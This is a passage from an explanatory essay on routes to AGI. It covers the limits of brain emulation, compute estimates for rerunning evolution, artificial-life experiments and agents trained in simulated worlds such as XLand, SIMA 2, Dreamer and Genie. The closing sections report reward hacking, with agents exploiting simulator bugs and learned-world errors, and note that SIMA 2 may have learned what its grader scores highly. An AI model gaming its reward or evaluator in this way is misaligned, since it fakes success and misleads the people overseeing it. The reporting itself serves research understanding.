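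Estimates of how much data a human connectome would take up also differ. Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* gives hundreds of exabytes (an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes), compared with 2,400 in the table. Image resolution could explain the difference. Using points 25 nanometres wide instead of 10 would take about 16 times less storage, or (25 / 10)<sup>3</sup>, which gives roughly 150 exabytes. Compression could reduce the data further, and Zanichelli and colleagues report methods that shrink images up to 128-fold. But coarser or heavily compressed images may make thin fibres harder to follow.

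### Why nobody can record every neuron

Builders of an emulation need recordings of neural activity to set values that the wiring doesn't show, such as how easily each neuron fires, and to check the finished model. Ideally, the recordings would capture every spike from every neuron while an animal behaves naturally, but nobody has recorded even 90% of any animal's neurons at once precisely enough to detect each spike.

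| Animal | Best coverage so far | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 50% of neurons | Less than a third when the worm moves freely |
| Larval zebrafish | About 80% of the brain | Usually too slow for single spikes; head held still |
| Mouse | About a million neurons, or 1% to 2% | 6 to 10 images per second; head held still |
| Human | About 100 neurons from one probe | 10 to 20 minutes during surgery |

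The larger recordings, such as ZAPBench, mostly use calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't resolve individual cells deep inside a large brain. Faster imaging also makes the signal noisier. Light arrives as separate photons, and a count of *N* photons has a random error of about √*N*. If a neuron gives off 100 detectable photons per image at 10 images per second, the error is 10%. At 1,000 images per second, each image gets one photon on average and the error is 100%. Brighter light would help, but too much of it heats and damages the tissue.

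Newer sensors respond directly to voltage and can show single spikes. Researchers have used them on tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish, but only for short periods. Electrodes also detect spikes precisely, but they have to enter the tissue. At 100 neurons per probe, recording every neuron in a human brain would take 860 million probes, and inserting them would destroy the brain.

Recording a million neurons ten times a second produces 10 million measurements per second. Schons estimates that a human brain would require measuring 86 billion neurons 200 times a second, or 17.2 trillion measurements per second, which is 1.7 million times as many. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every five years, though optical methods have recently sped this up. At the historical rate, going from a million neurons to 86 billion would take about 80 years,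 and physical limits could stop progress first. Optical recording in people would also require genetic engineering and opening the skull.

### Learning to read activity from structure

Zanichelli and colleagues propose getting around this by studying animals small enough to measure more completely. Researchers would record a fish's or fly's neurons, switch some on and off with light, then map the same animal's brain, including its important molecules. They would then train a model to predict each cell's and synapse's behavior from its appearance. After testing the model on animals not used in training, they would apply it to a map of a larger brain.

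The software that identifies neurotransmitters in fly connectomes is already a simple version of this, but the full method needs much richer data. The zebrafish behind ZAPBench is one of the few animals with both a recording of most of its brain and electron microscope images of the same tissue. The work that produced this data has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Data from a single fish can't show whether a rule holds for other fish, let alone other species.

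The inference could fail for several reasons, the most obvious being that the scan might lack the necessary information. A synapse's size, for example, only partly indicates its strength. Extra molecular markers might improve the estimate, but Schons warns that accurately modeling a neuron could require hundreds. PRISM stained for only five besides its barcodes.

A rule learned in fish could also be wrong for people. Human cortical neurons have more complex dendrites, and the same protein may have different effects in a different type of cell. Such an error would be systematic, so it would not average out. Researchers could look for these errors by injecting current into individual cells in living slices of surgically removed human brain and comparing the responses with the rule's predictions. A sensible first test would be whether the rule works in mice, where many more measurements are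 possible. If it failed there, it would be a poor basis for modelling a person.

Even good recordings may not be enough to find the right rule, because different combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties can produce the same activity. Switching neurons on and off helps tell these combinations apart. But an animal with its head held still in a laboratory shows only part of its behaviour, so a rule might fit all the recordings and still fail during sleep, fear or social contact.

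If the rule were only approximately right, a project aiming at AGI might still succeed by adjusting the model until it performed well on human tasks. Those adjustments would not restore one person's memories, because there would be no recording of the correct activity to adjust the model towards.

### Why learning rules are the hardest to measure

Without rules for how synapses change, an emulation could form no lasting memories. In a simple form, such a rule is

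Δ*w* = *F*(*a*, *b*, *m*),

where Δ*w* is the change in a synapse's strength, *a* and *b* are the recent activity of the sending and receiving cells, and *m* is the level of neuromodulators. To find *F*, researchers need to measure the same synapse before and after a change, and record *a*, *b* and *m* in between.

High-resolution imaging destroys the tissue, so each brain can be measured only once. A map of an adult brain shows the result of decades of changes, but many different rules and life histories could have produced it. Comparing maps of trained and untrained animals' brains may show that training strengthens a certain kind of connection on average. But the brains differed before training, so the comparison can't show how any particular synapse changed. The comparison also requires many brains, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it too expensive to map several connectomes, even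 for small pieces of mouse brain.

A single map contains some clues about how activity changes synapses. Sometimes one nerve fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron, so both have been exposed to nearly the same spikes. In 2015 Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues found that such pairs in the rat hippocampus were almost equal in size. This suggests that activity largely determines a synapse's size, but it doesn't show which patterns of activity make it grow.

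Microscopes can track the size of some synapses in living animals for weeks, mainly near the brain's surface, but size is only indirect evidence of strength. Recording everything else that *F* depends on is harder still. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemicals that modulate neurons. Most large recordings last minutes or hours, while learning can continue for years.

A project whose only goal is AGI might try to avoid scanning a whole human brain. It could map small samples from many people, use them to generate a typical young brain, and then teach it, much as Turing proposed educating a child program. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals anyway. But a brain built this way would start without an adult's knowledge, so it would depend on accurate learning rules even more than a scanned adult brain.

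## Could simulated evolution produce AGI, and how detailed would its world need to be?

Rerunning evolution in a computer would avoid the measurement problems of copying a brain, but it could take enormous computing power. The best-known estimate is that the nervous systems of all the animals that lived before humans evolved performed about 10<sup>41</sup> operations, and the largest computers of 2026 would need trillions of years to perform that many. Engineers might need far fewer operations than evolution did, but nobody knows how many fewer, or how realistic the simulated world would have to be.

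### The argument in premises

Moravec made the evolutionary argument informally, and Chalmers made it more carefully. Shulman and Bostrom set out Chalmers's version like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

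Most of the dispute is over the second step, and Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways to defend it. One, the argument from problem difficulty, is that a problem can't be extremely hard if a blind process solved it, so engineers will find some solution, by whatever method. This needs separate evidence that engineers are good enough at finding solutions, and anyone already very confident of that would not need the example of evolution.

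The argument from evolutionary algorithms is the one that involves a simulation. An evolutionary algorithm makes many slightly different programs, tests them, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. The argument is that computers fast enough to carry out as much selection as nature did should get similar results. The New Atlantis reported that Chalmers, in a talk on superintelligence, called simulated evolution the most plausible way to get beyond human intelligence and thought it would probably happen in a simulated world rather than in a robot.

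Engineers would have some advantages over nature. Shulman and Bostrom point out that most natural selection had little to do with intelligence. Much of it acted on contests between parasites and immune systems, for example, or on the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, which a computer doesn't need because it runs on electricity. Intelligence also has drawbacks, such as a brain that uses more energy and a longer childhood, and in a dangerous place an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck on a design that no small change improves. An engineer could instead select for intelligence with a series of gradually harder tests.

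Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether all this would cut the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

### What would it cost to rerun evolution?

Testing candidates usually takes most of the computation in an evolutionary algorithm. To find out how intelligent a simulated animal is, the computer has to simulate its brain as it develops, learns and acts. Shulman and Bostrom therefore estimated how many neurons were alive at any one time. They assumed 10<sup>19</sup> insects, each with the 10<sup>5</sup> neurons of a fruit fly, which is a high estimate because many insects have only a few thousand. They then multiplied the resulting 10<sup>24</sup> neurons by ten to cover all other animals. Humans add little to the total, because there were fewer than ten million of them before farming.

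Suppose the simulation has to get through a billion years of evolution in one year, and each neuron takes 1,000 FLOP/s in real time. It then needs

10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 10<sup>3</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP/s

for the whole year. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>, depending on how detailed the neurons are. The low end looks like a slip. They say that more abstract models would save a factor of 100 to 1,000, which only brings 10<sup>37</sup> down to 10<sup>34</sup>.

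Ajeya Cotra made the other well-known estimate in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which forecast when AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution would become affordable. Cotra used six "biological anchors", or guesses from biology about how much computing it would take to train such a system. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation for the evolution anchor. It treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode worm, with 10<sup>21</sup> of them alive at a time:

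10<sup>21</sup> animals × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10%.

Cotra's estimate is a total, while Shulman and Bostrom's is a speed that the computer must sustain for a year. A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so their 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP/s comes to 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's figure. Most of the gap comes from the choice of animal. Cotra's population, with about 300 neurons per worm, has a thirtieth as many neurons as Shulman and Bostrom's, and each neuron takes about a thirtieth as much computing.

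In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom compared their estimate with the fastest supercomputer of the time, at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, and concluded that another century of Moore's law would not close the gap. The largest AI data centres of 2026 have roughly the computing power of a million H100 chips, or 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at peak. Such a site could perform 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in a year, so 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would take it about three trillion years. To finish in one year, the search would have to be three trillion times as efficient as evolution. That is within the range of savings that Shulman and Bostrom mention, but they doubted that the real savings would be large enough.

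Replaying only the last part of evolution would take less computation. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gives 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP for a thousand generations of 10,000 individuals, which corresponds to recent human history. For 100,000 generations of a million individuals, or the whole evolution of *Homo sapiens*, it gives 10<sup>35</sup> to 10<sup>39</sup> FLOP. The low end of each range works out to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per individual, about what a human brain would use in thirty years at Carlsmith's best guess of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Even the lowest estimate would take a million H100s about 300 years. The simulation would also have to start with creatures almost as intelligent as people, which someone would first have to build.

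AI has since improved a great deal with nothing like this much computing. GPT-3, the most advanced language model when Cotra wrote, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back from 2026, finds that Cotra's forecast came out too late mainly because algorithms improved by about 200% a year, where Cotra had assumed 30%. It also finds that dropping the more exotic anchors would barely have changed the result. (It gives the evolution anchor as 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP, but the passage that Sempere quotes has 10<sup>41</sup>.)

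### Does the simulated world have to be realistic?

Both estimates count only brains. Sempere objects that neurons respond to a world, so the computer must simulate the world too. Even AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, summarises a similar point from Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's report. Lin would also count bodies, whose senses and limbs connect the brain to its surroundings, and expects the whole environment to take up a significant share of the computation.

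A simple world would need very little computation by comparison. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs hardware that performs about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running that hardware for a billion years would take 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and that doing the same with a supercomputer that simulated the Earth's atmosphere would take 4 × 10<sup>29</sup>. Both are negligible next to 10<sup>41</sup>. But neither world could hold 10<sup>21</sup> animals. A global weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into blocks kilometres wide, which are too large for a worm to affect.

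One commenter on the forum version of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* estimated how detailed a world Cotra's compute budget would allow. Spending an extra 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s on the environment would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is nearly 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s for each ten-metre square, about as much as a good graphics card provides, but only 4,000 FLOP/s for each worm. Giving every worm 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s would raise the total to 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP. The commenter doubted that the worms mattered much. If only ten billion larger animals needed detailed surroundings, the original 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s would give each of them as much compute as several hundred graphics cards.

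*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes much further. The essay argues that brains have no special status in evolution, because selection acts on DNA through everything that affects survival, including digestion and the weather. If so, a true upper bound would have to cover every molecule. Allowing one operation per atom per second, the calculation is

10<sup>10</sup> people × 10<sup>28</sup> atoms × 10<sup>6</sup> for all other life and the environment × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds = 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP.

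(The essay gives 10<sup>70</sup>, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typo.) One operation per second is far too few to follow an atom. At the 10<sup>15</sup> updates per second that Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for single molecules, the total would be 10<sup>75</sup>.

| What the computer simulates | Total FLOP | Years on a million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Recent human history only | 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> | 300 to 3 million |
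| Worm-sized brains since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10<sup>41</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Fly-sized brains, simple neurons (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Worms, each with detailed surroundings | 10<sup>48</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Every atom, once a second | 10<sup>60</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> |

The researcher Ege Erdil tried to use energy to set an upper limit on the total computation. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he took all the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, used Landauer's principle to convert it into a number of bit erasures, and then made large deductions for waste, which gave 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt repeated the calculation assuming that life converts energy into computation about as efficiently as the human body does, and got 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure.

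These numbers may set an upper limit on how much computing living things did, but not on how much is needed to simulate them. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. For example, a breaking wave takes little energy, but calculating where every drop lands would take a great deal.

Shulman and Bostrom think a much coarser world would be enough. They doubt that the environment most like nature is the best one for evolving intelligence. A designed world could select directly for abstract reasoning, whereas natural selection often favored fast instincts or sharp eyesight. It might consist of mathematical problems or a tournament of simple games. They also considered giving the evolving minds robot bodies so that the physics wouldn't have to be simulated, but robots can't operate faster than real time, and important stages of evolution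 might take millions of years.

Cotra's report also argues that simulating brains would probably still take more computing than simulating their world. Programs that play video games already use about as much computing as the games themselves, and Cotra thought larger programs could play the same games. If the world needed other intelligent creatures, they could be copies of the same model.

It is unclear which evolutionary pressures would be enough. Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, observed that nearly all intelligent animals are large and move around, and argued that mobility drove the evolution of vision and intelligence. If that is right, a simulated world needs varied terrain and things worth finding more than it needs accurate chemistry. But this is a guess based on a single planet, where animals that move also tend to hunt, hide and deal with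 one another, and those pressures may have driven intelligence too.

The coarse world is the more plausible choice for anyone who wanted to try this, but it weakens the original argument. Evolution on Earth produced intelligence in a world with real physics and millions of interacting species, which doesn't show that a tournament of simple games would produce it, however long the tournament ran. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to identify the least detailed world that would work. They gave up, partly because any answer would have rested on speculation about what might be enough for evolution to produce intelligence, rather than on what evolution did.

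### Was the Earth just lucky?

All of these estimates are for a single run of evolution. Intelligent beings always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't rule out that it almost never evolves elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case where it evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. A project to rerun evolution might then have to simulate an enormous number of planets before intelligence evolved on one.

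How seriously to take this depends on what people can infer from their own existence, which is unsettled. Suppose a coin toss decides how many people to create, each in a numbered room: ten if it lands heads, a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who exists. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% are, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. That makes tails a hundred times as likely before you look at the room number, so once you see the number, heads and tails are equally likely.

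The self-indication assumption strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that this would hold even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite hypothesis by a factor of a trillion trillion. They accept that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence.

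Under the self-sampling assumption, our own existence is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, but facts that our existence did not require can still be evidence. The best of these is the one Moravec relied on, that clever animals evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large brains, good memories and the use of tools. *Robots That Rove*, an early essay from Moravec's laboratory, mentions that small octopuses can learn to open a container of food. Crows separated from our ancestors about 300 million years ago, and one captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Humans could have evolved on a planet without clever crows or octopuses, so the existence of these animals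 is evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal is not extraordinarily hard.

This evidence doesn't cover the origin of neurons or the final step to human-level intelligence. Crows, octopuses and humans all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so neurons could have been a stroke of luck (although some biologists now think that comb jellies evolved theirs separately). Human-level intelligence also appeared only once, so people who estimate the number of alien civilisations often treat it as a one-off (Mussini 2023, *Children of time*). But Shulman and Bostrom argue that the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following, as humans did when they drove their closest relatives to extinction. They also warn that an octopus's brain may work in a way that can't develop much further, just as early chess programs could beat people but couldn't be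 developed into anything near general intelligence.

The timing of human evolution also suggests that intelligence probably required only a handful of very improbable steps. Suppose it requires *n* steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet remains habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen, the chance that the last one comes within a fraction *f* of the habitable period is about *f*<sup>n</sup>. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through the Earth's habitable period. For seven steps, the chance of being at least that early is 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21%, the figure the economist Robin Hanson also obtained. For a hundred steps, it is about two in ten billion. In this model the steps are also spaced fairly evenly, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one is likely to have occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

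But even one step could be almost impossibly hard. Erdil's *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* estimates how much compute this would add. In its model, with n hard steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance of success by 2<sup>n</sup>. Erdil used a figure from Hanson's work, that a civilisation arises on about one in 10<sup>20</sup> planets in ten billion years. To make success likely on one planet, evolution would have to run 10<sup>20/n</sup> times as long. That is only 100 times as long with ten hard steps, which would raise Cotra's total to 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP, but 10<sup>20</sup> times as long with one hard step, which would raise it to 10<sup>61</sup> FLOP.

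Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil later judged the correction to be probably no more than a factor of a million. The size of the correction depends entirely on Hanson's figure, which comes from a model of why we see no aliens and could easily be wrong. The selection effect therefore makes the evolutionary argument less certain but doesn't defeat it. The effect matters least if engineers can supply something equivalent to neurons themselves, as AI researchers may already have done.

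### What has artificial life produced?

People have run small versions of this experiment since the early 1990s. In Tierra, the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that copied itself in a shared block of computer memory. Random errors served as mutations, and a routine deleted old and faulty programs to make room. The programs soon evolved behaviours that Ray had not designed. Parasites of only 45 instructions appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, and some evolved ways to exploit the parasites.

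But the programs tended to get shorter, because short programs copy faster, and after a while nothing fundamentally new appeared. Ray later ran Tierra across a network of computers to give the programs a larger and more varied world. He hoped this would set off something like the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared, but it didn't.

Avida, a descendant of Tierra, gives programs extra processor time for solving logic problems. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used it to study how complex abilities evolve. They ran 50 populations of 3,600 programs and rewarded nine logical operations. The hardest, called "equals", compares two numbers bit by bit, and 23 of the populations evolved it. When the researchers rewarded only "equals", none of 50 populations evolved it.

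This is good evidence that a very coarse world can produce complex abilities, as long as it rewards the steps along the way. Evolving AGI this way would be harder. Lenski and colleagues knew which simpler operations lead to "equals", but nobody knows which steps lead to general intelligence. Avida also rewards only nine operations, so once a program can perform them all, there is no selection for a tenth.

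POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), released in 2019 by Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley, was an attempt to make the world harder as its inhabitants improved. It evolves two-dimensional obstacle courses while training a simulated two-legged walker for each one. It keeps a new course only if the course is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it regularly tries walkers on one another's courses. After picking up useful skills on other courses, some walkers learned to cross terrain that others, trained by the same method, could not cross when they started on it directly.

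The original POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, such as gaps, stumps and steps, and it eventually ran out of courses that were both new and solvable. A 2020 version could create landscapes of almost any shape, and it was still producing new solvable courses when the experiment ended. But the walkers still only walked, and nothing in that world would have rewarded them for planning ahead or communicating. A longer run would therefore probably have produced better walkers on more unusual terrain.

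All these experiments are tiny compared with natural evolution. One Avida population went through about 16,000 generations, or some 60 million programs, while Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have lived on Earth. The experiments' failure to produce intelligence is therefore weak evidence that evolution on a computer can't produce it. But Tierra and the first POET stopped producing anything new before their computing time ran out, which suggests that their worlds were too limited and that more computing alone would not have helped.

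Tierra and Avida both needed a handwritten self-copying program to start evolution, but more recent work has done without one. In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google filled a memory with short random programs, none of which could copy itself. They repeatedly joined two at random, ran them as one program and separated them again. In about 40% of runs of the experiment, self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds and took over.

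Other researchers have used language models to get past the limits of a fixed world. OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to write new environments and tasks as code, so it isn't restricted to obstacle courses. In Digital Red Queen, from January 2026, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues had a language model rewrite programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another. Each new program had to beat the earlier champions. Over many rounds, the programs got better against human-written opponents they hadn't faced before, and separate runs produced similar strategies, a small case of convergent evolution.

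Using a language model to suggest sensible changes avoids much of the waste in blind mutation, and is one of the savings Shulman and Bostrom hoped engineers would find. But the model learned which changes are sensible from human writing and code, so its success is weak evidence about whether evolution could reach human-level intelligence without intelligent help.

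## Can agents become generally intelligent by learning in simulated worlds?

People acquire most of their abilities within a lifetime, using brains that evolution produced. Some researchers therefore propose skipping evolution and starting with an artificial neural network and a good learning method. They would place the network in a rich simulated world and let it become generally capable there. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards.

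So far, agents that started without human data have become versatile only inside the worlds they were trained in. Agents that started as language models have become much more general, and the simulated worlds that have helped them most are software environments rather than simulated landscapes.

### Why train in a simulation?

A simulated agent can practise faster than real time, in thousands of copies at once, and restart from the same moment as often as needed. Its mistakes do no damage. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) point out that letting a half-trained robot practise in the real world is often unsafe, and that someone has to reset the scene after each attempt.

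Silver and Sutton (2025), two pioneers of reinforcement learning, make the best-known case for learning from experience and not only from human writing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI companies have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong model, and that imitation can't discover what no human knows. Experience doesn't run out in the same way, because a better agent reaches new situations and so generates new data. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by trial and error.

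They also cite the hypothesis that a single reward might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because achieving even a simple goal in a complex environment can take many skills.

But Silver and Sutton mostly want agents to learn from the real world, through sensors, computers and laboratory equipment. They describe training in simulators as an earlier era that produced champions at Go and video games but no agents that could handle open-ended problems with unclear goals. They also think the slowness of the real world makes learning from it safer. As The Decoder summarises it, an agent that has to wait for the results of a medical study can't improve recklessly fast. Training agents in a fast simulation removes that limit.

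### XLand and AdA

Google DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) explains that AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from only the rules, but had to train separately on each game. DeepMind built XLand to find out whether one agent could learn to play games it had never seen.

XLand is a three-dimensional world of ramps, platforms and simple coloured objects. Software generates both the landscape and the rules, so one game might reward an agent for putting a purple pyramid near a yellow sphere, and another for keeping an opponent away from it. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. At ten steps a second, that would take more than 600 years.

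*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports that when agents were tested on games they had not trained on, they failed completely on only a small percentage, and that those games were impossible for people too. This standard is lenient, because an agent that earns any reward avoids complete failure. Still, the agents had no human demonstrations to copy.

Its successor, AdA (short for Adaptive Agent), played each task several times in a row, and its memory carried over from one attempt to the next. Training favoured agents that used early attempts to find out how a task worked and later ones to score. AdA learned to improve at a new task within a few attempts, without any change to its network's weights.

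*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares AdA with human players on 30 new tasks that researchers wrote by hand. Both improved with practice, and on most tasks AdA's score rose at least as fast as the humans'.

This is good evidence that variety can produce adaptable agents. But every test took place in XLand, with the same kinds of objects and the same physics as in training. AdA can't cook dinner or read a contract, as a human player can, because nothing in XLand required it to learn how.

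### SIMA 2

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, that plays video games as a person does, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Gemini already knew a great deal before this training, which used three research environments and seven commercial games. Most of the data came from recordings of human players, and reinforcement learning followed.

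In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced human players. The researchers then tested it on two games kept out of its training. In Minecraft, it completed some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. Gemini's training data presumably included a lot about Minecraft, so the other game, a 2024 Viking survival game called ASKA, is a fairer test of how the agent performs in unfamiliar surroundings. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor there by more than ten percentage points.

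On their first attempts, people new to these games succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team conclude that their agent is approaching a human beginner. But the team had to compare it with people's first attempts because people learned the games within two or three tasks, which SIMA 2 can't do without further training.

SIMA 2 can train without human help. One copy of Gemini sets tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another copy of Gemini watches the video and scores each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts. On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, it first passed less than a quarter, with 50 as the passing score, and eventually passed all of them. Since Gemini also graded the training, the improvement could partly reflect learning what Gemini scores highly. A separate run gives better evidence. People instructed the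 trained agent to progress through the game, and it built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

Training on games lowered SIMA 2's score by 15% on a mathematics test and by almost 20% on a science test, compared with the original model. The SIMA Team call the loss minor, but losing almost a fifth of the score in one kind of ability to improve another is a poor trade for anyone aiming at AGI.

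### Worlds that a network has learned

Programmers wrote the rules of XLand and Minecraft. A world model is instead a network that learns from recordings to predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Given all the images so far and the actions taken, it predicts the next image:

image<sub>t+1</sub> ≈ *F*(image<sub>1</sub>, …, image<sub>t</sub>; action<sub>1</sub>, …, action<sub>t</sub>).

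Repeating this many times a second produces a world that a person or an agent can move around in.

Dreamer 4, from Hafner and colleagues, learned Minecraft this way:

1. Its world model learned to predict 2,541 hours of recorded human play.
2. The agent learned to imitate the human players, and to predict which situations earn a reward on each of 20 tasks.
3. The agent practised inside the world model's predictions, without touching the real game. Each practice run was short and began from a recorded moment, and a learned estimate stood in for rewards that would come later.

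The researchers then tested it in the real game, in 1,000 one-hour episodes that each began in a new world with no equipment. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It found diamonds in 0.7% of episodes. Experienced players find them in about 20 minutes. An agent that started from a pretrained vision-language model but only imitated the human players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

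Practice in an imagined world therefore carried over to the real game. But the imagined world was modeled on that same game, and the researchers supplied the order of tasks that leads to diamonds. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier Dreamer that worked out the order itself, without human data, but had to play the real game for up to 100 million time steps, or about two months at normal speed.

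Ordinary video is plentiful, but few recordings include the player's keystrokes. Hafner and colleagues found that giving their world model keystrokes for only 100 of its 2,541 hours of video achieved at least 85% of the benefit of including them for every hour. The model also applied what it had learned about keystrokes to two regions of the game that it had seen only in video without keystrokes. If this holds for video of the real world, a world model could learn from far more than games.

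Google DeepMind's Genie models, which generate new worlds from written descriptions, come closer to that. The company calls such models a stepping stone to AGI because they allow training in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments" (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). Genie 3 produced 24 images a second and stayed consistent for a few minutes, and its visual memory of a place lasted about a minute. SIMA 2 trained on city scenes in Genie 3, mostly by navigating to objects, and then did better on most of the tasks in natural landscapes it had not trained on. Gemini again scored the results.

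Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced its replacement in *Genie 4* on 27 October 2026. Genie 4 adds sound, more natural human movement and steering by Gemini models, which interpret the user's instructions and plan events as the world runs. But Google DeepMind says that it supports only about a minute of continuous interaction and that objects can still change or drift. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, collected examples that viewers had spotted in the company's videos, including a castle tower that changed from square to round.

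### How agents exploit a simulator's errors

A reinforcement learning agent searches for behavior that earns a reward, and exploiting a mistake in the simulation may be the easiest way to get it. In 2019 OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes, and seekers learned to climb in over ramps. When the hiders locked the ramps in place, the seekers learned to climb onto a box, grip it, and ride it across the floor to the shelter. This would be impossible in a real room, but the simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet weren't on the ground, and the box they gripped moved with them.

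Learned worlds have more such errors, and the errors are harder to find. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned version of a scene from the video game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives. The agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever throwing fireballs. It survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the learned game, close to the maximum of 2,100, but only 193 in the real one, fewer than the 210 achieved by moving at random.

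Ha and Schmidhuber fixed this by making the world model's predictions more random, so that no trick worked reliably. Training in this less predictable simulation improved the agent's performance in the real game, where it survived 1,092 steps, compared with 918 in the learned one.

Dreamer 4 uses a different safeguard, which penalizes the agent during imagined practice for behaving very differently from the human players in the recordings. The penalty keeps the agent in situations the world model predicts well, but also makes it less likely to discover something no player has tried.

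### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when an agent applies a skill it learned in simulation to the real world. For example, a robot hand trained in simulation might learn to hold a cube with a grip that exactly suits the simulator's friction. If the plastic of a real cube is more slippery, the hand drops it.

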